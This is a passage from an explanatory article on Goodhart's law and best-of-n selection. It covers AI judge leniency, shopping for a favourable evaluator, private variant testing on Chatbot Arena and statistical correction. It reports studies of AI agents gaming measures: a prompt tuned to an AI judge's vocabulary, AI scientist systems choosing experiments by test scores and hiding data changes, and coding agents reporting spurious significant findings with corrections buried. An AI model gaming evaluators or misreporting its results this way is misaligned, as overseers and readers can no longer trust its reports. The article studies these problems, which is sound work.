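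The table above shows regressional Goodhart. Selecting for high scores selects for high error as well as high quality, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. With normally distributed errors, this wastes effort but never reverses progress, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it. It considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate, because the relationship between score and quality can change suddenly.

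In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer match the damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model gives a good answer (acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The evaluator's score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the bad answer has a lot of, so the bad answer scores highest at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good one and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

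Anyone comparing the two common answers would conclude that the score works. We can extend the example by letting the agent sample several answers and return the highest-scoring one.

| Answers sampled | Average score | Average acceptability | Bad answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |

The score keeps rising as the agent draws more samples, but acceptability peaks at four. From 19 samples on, the agent would do better to return its first answer without reading it.

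Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals that knows how someone will use the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that revising a prompt in a production AI system raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Keeping whichever prompt scores best is enough to produce this result, even if nobody intends it.

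Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form of Goodhart's law includes changing the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one has much the same effect.

An agent that keeps returning to a favourable evaluator also learns that evaluator's tastes. Suppose quality, one evaluator's tastes and answer noise each vary between drafts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of five drafts then scores 20.1 points above average, with 6.7 points from each source. If the same evaluator scores that draft again, the gain from noise disappears but the gain from taste remains, so the draft still scores 13.4 points above average and most of the gain seems genuine. A new random evaluator would on average put it only 6.7 points above.

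More feedback from the same evaluator doesn't solve this. An agent can remove the noise by averaging many answers per draft, but half of what it then selects for is still that evaluator's taste. With a new random evaluator each time, individual tastes average out, but the agent can still learn to exploit any error the whole pool shares, such as a bias toward long answers.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

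AI developers often use best-of-n deliberately. A language model writes n answers, a reward model (a model trained to predict people's preferences) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers measure how far this moves the system from its normal behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer, averaged over the answers returned.

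Give each possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so an answer at that rank has become $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. For the best of $n$, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, and the divergence is therefore

$$\log n + (n-1)\,E[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

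This is 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100.

This formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved. Researchers had long treated it as exact. Its derivation assumes that no two answers tie, but a real model can give the same answer twice. If a model has only two answers, both equally likely, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that repeats are unlikely.

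The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 10 samples to 100 adds only 2.2, but best-of-n can make a particular answer up to n times as likely. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that always earns the top score, the selected answer will contain it about 1% of the time with 10 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

The divergence is also an average, so it can stay small while one rare kind of answer becomes much more common. Raising the trick from 0.1% to 5% of all answers, with the rest reduced in proportion, gives a divergence of only 0.15, about a tenth of the bound for the best of 10. Wahi therefore argues that divergence alone can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are. A method that changes a model only slightly may exploit a flaw in the evaluator, while one that changes it much more may do so in a direction where the evaluator is accurate.

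A pool of evaluators can have rare flaws too. If one evaluator in a hundred passes everything, a single random draw selects that evaluator 1% of the time, but an agent with 100 draws has a 63% chance of getting them at least once. An organiser who checks ten evaluators at random will miss the problem about nine times in ten.

### From one curve to several

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these to pick the best of n answers, and checked the winners with the large model. The large model's score first rose with n and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they fitted the curve

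$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't produce a fall, so they concluded that the errors had some other shape or that another form of Goodhart was at work.

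Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and later research has found no universal curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, where further optimizing is useless, from a strong version, where it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out several cases for best-of-n, assuming that true quality has upper and lower limits.

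| Scoring errors | True quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace, with somewhat thicker tails | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | Returns to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but largest for bad work | Can end below that of a random pick |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is little evidence of quality. If the scores of bad answers vary the most, bad answers get most of the highest scores.

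Gui and colleagues also explain when a fall will show up. If $Q(u)$ is the average quality of answers at rank $u$, the winner's average quality is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

For large n, almost all the weight lies near $u = 1$. At n = 64, nearly half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A flaw confined to the top share $d$ of scores therefore has little effect until n reaches about $1/d$. A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail in that top share.

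They found such failures to be rare in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top eighth of answers was worse than average. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. For three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, any selection made the results worse. The other 59 combinations are reassuring only up to 32 samples, because a pool of that size can't show how good the best of a thousand answers would be.

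In the six bad cases, limiting n raised accuracy by about 9 points over taking the best of 32. Soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds, did equally well. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method and finds that it helps most when the reward model is poor.

### Readers who know about the selection

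The optimizer's curse misleads people when they take a selected score at face value. Suppose instead that a college knows every applicant reports the best of five marks from random evaluators. It can subtract 16.4 points from each reported mark, which makes the marks right on average. The corrected marks are also more precise than single random marks, because the highest of several normal draws varies less than one draw does. Their standard error is 9.5 points, compared with 14.1 for one random mark.

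*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) works out when selection helps or hurts the reader. In the simplest version of the model, a reader sees the highest of $k$ scores, each equal to the true value plus noise, and knows $k$. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the noise is below $x$, a larger $k$ always helps the reader when the logarithm of $-\log F$ is concave, and always hurts when it is convex. A larger $k$ therefore helps with normal noise and hurts with exponential noise, where scores are usually a little too high and occasionally far too high. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case. Selection shifts the noise distribution up by $\log k$ without changing its shape, so the reader can subtract $\log k$ and is neither helped nor hurt.

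The comparison is with one random score. A college that saw all five marks could average them and reduce the standard error to 6.3, so selection is still worse than full disclosure.

The college also has to know how many marks each applicant collected. If half of them asked once and half asked five times, the reported marks are 8.2 points too high on average. Subtracting 8.2 from every mark leaves those who asked once 8.2 points too low on average and the others 8.2 points too high. The standard error is then 14.6, slightly more than if everyone had asked once. Di Tillio and colleagues agree that uncertainty about $k$ tends to hurt the reader, but show that an uncertain selection can sometimes still serve the reader better than a random score.

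A reader who doesn't know that a score was selected can still benefit from the selection. Suppose the noise is normal and the reader accepts only very high scores. Reporting the better of two scores then lets many good candidates pass who would have narrowly failed, while few bad ones pass. This benefit depends on the reader having been inclined to reject.

Selection can also hurt the agent. If the reader expects five attempts and discounts for them, an agent that makes only one looks worse than it is, so every agent makes five. With Gumbel noise, the discount cancels the whole benefit, and the agent loses what it spent on the extra attempts. It would be better off if it could publicly commit to a single attempt. A reader may still choose to allow selection, because agents who would never pay for a fair test may pay for one they can influence.

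Discounting works because the essay has a quality that the reader can estimate. It doesn't help when the evaluator's answer sets the agent's goal, as the parents' answers did in the career example.

### When the agent would rather have a lottery

If others suspect that an agent chose in its own favor, the agent can lose so much that it would prefer not to choose at all. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who picks one policy from several and a responder who accepts or rejects it. Rejection gives both sides 0. A policy of type $x$ gives the proposer $x$ and the responder $2 - x$, and types are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A randomly chosen policy therefore gives each side 1 on average, and about 86% of policies benefit both.

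Suppose first that the responder can never examine the proposal. The proposer then always offers the policy with the highest $x$, which with $K$ policies averages

$$1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$$

With three policies this is 1.83, so the responder still expects a small benefit and accepts, and the proposer earns 1.83. With four it is 2.08, so the responder expects a loss and rejects everything, and the proposer earns nothing. A lottery would earn the proposer 1 in either case, because the responder would accept a random policy, so adding the fourth policy makes the lottery better for the proposer.

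Ali and colleagues then let the responder examine the proposal one time in four, with eight policies available. The risk of detection makes the proposer more careful, and 84% of proposals benefit both sides. When the responder can't examine the proposal, it accepts only about 17% of the time, which brings the overall acceptance rate to 34%. It doesn't accept unexamined proposals more often because the proposer would then pick selfish policies more often.

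| How the proposal arises | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| A lottery chooses | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| The proposer is bound to offer a policy that benefits both, if there is one | 1.47 | 0.53 |

The lottery raises the proposer's payoff by about 55%. A binding promise to offer only mutually beneficial policies would raise it even more, but is hard to enforce because the responder usually can't tell which policies those are. A lottery is easier to check because the responder only needs to verify the draw.

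An agent with good work is in a similar position when readers know it could have picked its evaluator from a long list. A random evaluator may give it a lower score than a chosen one, but readers have less reason to discount that score. The agent gets this benefit only if readers can see that the draw was fair and that the agent didn't redraw in secret.

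## Measurements of how much evaluators differ

The more evaluators disagree about the same piece of work, the larger the error of a random draw and the more an agent can gain by shopping. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits people's errors much as the earlier model of a score does, but adds a term for the difficulty of the item. If everyone answers each item once, researchers can measure average leniency, but they can't tell a settled view of one item from a passing lapse. To separate those, they need the same people to answer the same items again.

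### Twelve AI judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a study of this kind, run in August 2026 and preregistered, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve AI models scored the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The scores vary for four reasons.

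| Source of variation | Share of total variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| The essays and their topics | 60.1% | 121 |
| The judge's leniency | 16.7% | 64 |
| The judge's view of particular essays or topics | 15.4% | 61 |
| Answer noise | 7.8% | 43 |

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays an average of 30 points above their existing human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them an average of 189 points below. Noise was the smallest source of error, and part of it came from a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Averaging repeated scores from one judge therefore reduces only the smallest source of error.

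The judges' 16.7% share would be smaller if the essays were more varied. The 64-point figure doesn't depend on how varied the essays are, so it is the better one to use elsewhere. The human scores came from online marking services that didn't record who marked what, so the study is stronger evidence of how far the judges differ than of which one is right.

Sunkavalli compared AI judges with humans on 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained raters. Across the four essay tasks, the gap between the harshest and most lenient of eleven AI judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. This comparison favors the humans, because the extremes of eleven judges will usually be further apart than two raters. Comparing standard deviations is fairer, and by that measure the AI judges' leniency still varied 8 to 15 times as much, though each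 human figure comes from only one pair of raters.

Despite the 1% figure, trained raters still disagreed about individual essays. On one task, marked from 1 to 6, the typical difference between two raters' marks was 0.63. Since the marks are whole numbers, keeping the higher of the two would raise the average mark by up to 0.2, or 4% of the range. Training seems to have removed nearly all the difference in leniency while still leaving a shopper something to gain.

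Other groups of people differ much more in leniency. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four human raters scored the same 148 team submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36.

### Why correlation with human scores hides leniency

Developers often choose an AI judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant $c$ to every score changes nothing:

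$$\text{corr}(X + c,\, Y) = \text{corr}(X, Y)$$

Leniency is such a constant. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, but Sonnet's scores were on average 149 points lower. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at the correlations would think the judges were nearly interchangeable.

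The difference matters a lot when there is a pass mark. With Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would fail despite having passed on their human scores. After Sunkavalli estimated the judge's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but another 16% of essays passed when they should have failed. The correction removes the judge's overall leniency or severity but not its deviations on particular essays, which were almost as large in this study.

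A fixed judge can also change when its provider updates the model. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Nova Lite and its successor. If an organiser names a model but not its version, the agent can gain by choosing whether to submit before or after an update. Naming the version helps only while the provider keeps it available, and one of the twelve judges became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

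Evaluators show similar differences in pass-or-fail verdicts. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second AI judge repeated a benchmark's integrity check on 30 papers written by AI research agents. The official judge had passed 6 papers, and the second passed 12. When a judge checked the same paper more than once, it gave the same answer to at least 93% of the individual questions, so noise can't explain much of the gap. The two judges ran in different software with different access to files, so the model itself may not be the cause. An agent allowed to choose between the judges would benefit whatever the cause.

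### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Leniency is about one evaluator differing from the rest. Evaluators can also make the same mistakes, and then a large panel contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose $k$ evaluators have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

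The effective sample size is the number of independent evaluators whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation this is $k$. With any positive correlation it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many evaluators the organiser adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) later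 tested 32 models on tasks from the same collection and found them worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent judges.

We can use Kohli's results to compare an organiser who takes a majority vote with an agent who shops for a wrong answer. The average judge was wrong 32% of the time. A majority vote was wrong 28% of the time, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have brought this down to about 6%. At least one of the nine judges was wrong on 71% of the items, compared with 97% if their errors had been independent. So correlation destroyed most of the benefit of voting but well under half of the benefit of shopping. (An agent that needs one particular wrong label would succeed less often than 71%, because there are two wrong labels for each item.)

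The same imbalance appears when evaluators give scores. The table is for nine evaluators whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and its values come from the earlier formula for the best of several correlated scores.

| Correlation between errors | Effective sample size | Standard error of the average | Gain from the best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
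| 0.39 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 4.7 |

Correlation between evaluators makes both averaging and shopping less effective, but it affects averaging sooner. At a correlation of 0.39, the standard error of the average has doubled, while the shopper keeps 78% of the gain. Averaging can't remove an error that all evaluators share, whereas a shopper only needs them to differ in the rest of their error. An organiser therefore can't conclude from a low effective sample size that shopping isn't worthwhile.

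Shopping for a favorable evaluator stops being worthwhile only when evaluators nearly agree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that three AI judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5 to the Thai essay that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. Keeping the best mark instead of the average gains 2.7 points with the human examiners and 0.3 with the AI judges.

### What effective sample size leaves out

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports a somewhat lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The judges had to pick the better of two AI responses in cases where a trusted answer was available. The ten judges were five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, but there was no sign on this task that sharing a prompt style or a model family made errors more alike.

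Better models shared more of their mistakes. Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the three an effective sample size of only 1.4. Combining six leading models with five of the small ones raised it to 3.8, but a vote of those eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three. Effective sample size measures how much averaging reduces variance, so a panel of poor judges with unrelated errors can score well on it.

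The effective number of judges also depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues' 32 judges were equivalent to about two when the task was to match a single correct label, and to between 2.3 and 3.8 when the same answers were used to reproduce how human opinion divides between the labels.

Ignoring the correlation can lead an organiser to announce a winner too soon. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 items, ignoring it means treating the results as 1,000 separate votes. Hossain and colleagues simulated many such panels, and for one type of question this method found a significant difference in 28% of panels where a test that counted each item once did not.

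People may be more independent than AI judges, but the evidence is weak. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The estimate comes from drawing labels at random from everyone's pooled answers without tracking who gave which, so it doesn't capture any habit that makes one person err repeatedly or two people err together.

### People who rate AI answers

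In the small emoji study described earlier, ratings depended much more on who was rating than on which AI system had produced the emojis. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that the annotator's identity accounts for 22.1% of the variation in ratings and the system for 0.7%. When differences between systems are set aside, the annotator accounts for 29.1% of the remaining variance, and annotators' reactions to particular sentences account for another 22.9%.

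The three annotators' averages have a standard deviation of 0.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 19% of the range, compared with 6% for the twelve essay judges. But with only three annotators, the estimate is very imprecise. Under the usual assumptions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about half of 0.76 to six times it. Each annotator also rated each output only once, so the study can't show how much of the leftover variation is noise.

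When researchers asked the same people twice, the consistency of their answers varied greatly with the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they did so in only 17 of 29, not much better than chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and their repeated ratings never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Different annotators still agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, so an agent could gain more there by asking someone else than the little it could gain by asking the same person again.

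Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where one annotator rated nearly the same thing more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They analysed 44 such repeats of identical content and found an average difference of 35 points, which isn't typical because the sample included only repeats at least 15 points apart. The second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, gives a less selective measure. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. An agent rated by annotators like these can sometimes get a different rating by rewording its submission.

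Removing inconsistent annotators reduces noise, but it also changes the pool's mean rating. In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Consistency checks also miss anyone who reliably answers a different question from the one intended, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

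### What the measured spread is worth to a shopper

Sunkavalli's audit is the best source for a worked example because it separately measures judges' leniency, their views of particular essays, and noise. Adding the three variances gives a standard deviation of 98 points out of 1,000 for scores from new judges, compared with 43 for repeated scores from one judge. Both figures measure how much scores for a single essay differ, so they don't need to be reduced further for correlation. The table assumes normal distributions and a large pool of judges as varied as these twelve models.

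| Judgments | Standard error if the organiser averages new judges | Gain if the agent keeps the best from one judge | Gain if the agent keeps the best from new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | 24 | 55 |
| 5 | 44 | 50 | 114 |
| 10 | 31 | 67 | 151 |

The average of five different judges' scores therefore estimates the pool mean with a standard error of about 44 points, but if the submitter can keep only the highest score, it overstates the pool mean by about 114 points on average. If an essay has a pool mean of 500 and needs 600 to pass, one random judge passes it 15% of the time, and at least one of five passes it 57% of the time.

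Twelve models are a small sample of judges. If we treat them as a random draw from a larger pool, the true standard deviation of leniency could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 108 points, which puts the gain from five new judges between about 100 and 150. The twelve judges also averaged 88 points below the human scores, so the pool mean does not match the human standard.

An agent that already knows the judges' averages doesn't need to retry. It could send every essay to Llama 3.3 70B and score 118 points more on average than with a random judge from the panel.

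## Experiments on AI agents and AI rankings that keep the best result

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, and developers can't choose who judges their models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform draws the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. This is close to random assignment, but in early 2025 some developers could improve their position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

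### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers entered several unreleased variants at once under code names, saw how each scored, and published only the one they preferred. The researchers sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models' answers about their origins can be wrong. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

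Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores, and voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. After $n$ votes against equally good opponents, the standard error of a score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The table applies the earlier best-of-n figures to identical copies, whose scores differ only by this noise, and to variants whose true differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues use the 20-point value as an illustration.

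| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they differ | Real part of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

So if the variants differ this much, about nine tenths of the gain reflects a real preference among Arena's visitors for the chosen variant, and the optimizer's curse accounts for the rest. The ranking is still unfair to a rival that tests a single model, and the gain doesn't help the public if the provider releases a different variant. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one on sale.

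The size of the gain in the paper's simulation is uncertain. The summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, but the detailed account gives about 50 points for twenty. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because twenty variants must gain more than ten. A 50-point gain from twenty variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from ten requires about 65. The 50-point gain fits the rest of the paper much better.

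Private testing also gives a provider more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use to learn what they like. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on Arena-style questions, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Choosing voters at random doesn't prevent this, because the model is learning the preferences of the whole pool.

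### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators of LMArena, now called Arena, disputed what this proved. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said they planned improvements but argued that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by expected noise. They added that any provider could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed. The Decoder reports that the operators also defended testing before release as a legitimate way to choose among variants.

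They were right about the noise, since the published margins of error imply that two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The two larger variants probably did differ, because chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time. But a provider exploits noise when it publishes the higher of two scores. With margins this wide, it gains about 6 points on average, even though each score is a fair estimate. Giving every provider equal permission to test doesn't remove the advantage, because a large company usually has more variants to submit.

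Arena's later rules address part of the problem. Under its policy, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), an unreleased model's score is preliminary until the model is publicly released. The provider must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. These requirements make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but by themselves they don't stop a provider from testing several models and making that commitment only for the best one.

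### AI scientists that select on the test score

An AI scientist system is software that carries out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. In machine learning, a researcher normally divides a project's data into three parts. The researcher trains a model on the first, uses the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keeps the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If the researcher chooses between versions by their test scores instead, the final measurement becomes a best-of-n score.

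Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, with the first ranked best on all three parts of the data and the fifth ranked worst. They then reversed the test scores, giving the best one to the fifth candidate, and left everything else unchanged. Each system's selection step picked a winner 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

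| System | Scores | Picked the candidate best in training and validation | Picked the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in finished papers, because real candidates rarely have test scores that run exactly opposite to their other scores. Both systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

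Readers would struggle to spot such selection. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of projects, half of which reported results selected this way. The auditor classified 53.5% of the projects correctly from the finished papers alone, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, it classified 70% correctly but still wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects.

Other tests in the study found carelessness more than self-interest. Neither system trained on the test data. When Luo and colleagues listed two equally valid measures of accuracy, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported 100% accuracy on data with enough wrong labels to limit an honest score to about 70% or 80%. It had replaced or cut down the supplied data, and its papers didn't always mention this.

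### Significant findings where there is no effect

Coding agents can also search through statistical analyses. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes they recorded, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact regression. A single analysis chosen in advance should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

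The last column below converts each agent's rate into the number of independent tests that would produce at least one significant result equally often.

| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

If the outcomes were unrelated, an agent could reach Opus's rate by trying each of the 18 combinations of outcome and date once and reporting the best result. The GPT models' rates require a wider search. By their own count, Opus, Sonnet and Sol typically ran more than 300 tests, but many were small variations on one another and gave few new chances of a lucky result.

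Each chosen analysis was sound on its own. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new data with no effect, they got significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

The agents were asked for something compelling, which encouraged this, but they were also told to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. When they reported a significant finding, Opus, Sonnet and Sol nearly always included a correction for multiple tests somewhere in the report, and Luna did so 58% of the time. But no agent returned the corrected figure as its main result, and only 7% to 25% of these reports gave it in their opening, so someone who read only the opening would often miss this warning.

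### Measuring selection by replaying the agent

An AI agent can analyse a dataset again from the same instructions with no memory of its first attempt, which a person can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of $p$, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's saved code on each. They call a subsample favorable if the code gives a p-value of $p$ or less. They run a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples of both kinds and record how often it chooses the same analysis, with rate $a_1$ for favorable subsamples and $a_0$ for the others.

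Without an effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of $p$ or less with probability $p$. Among all the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis, the favorable share is therefore

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

The p-value stays the same if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, but rises if the agent chooses it more often when the result is favorable.

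In one application, a prompt written in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The data covered 154,921 survey respondents in 46 countries. Luna tried six outcomes and chose government support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its p-value was 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable replays (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). The formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.030, which is 2.42 times the original because Luna chose this analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was at least this strong as it did overall. The finding remained significant after the correction, so a selected result isn't necessarily false.

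In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays for each finding. The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers added a moderate effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test found a significant result 49.5% of the time.

The method assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on a smaller sample and describes its analysis truthfully. It also holds the prompt fixed, so the replays don't capture the selection that happens when a person keeps rewording the request until they get an answer they like.

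### When agents did not keep the best result

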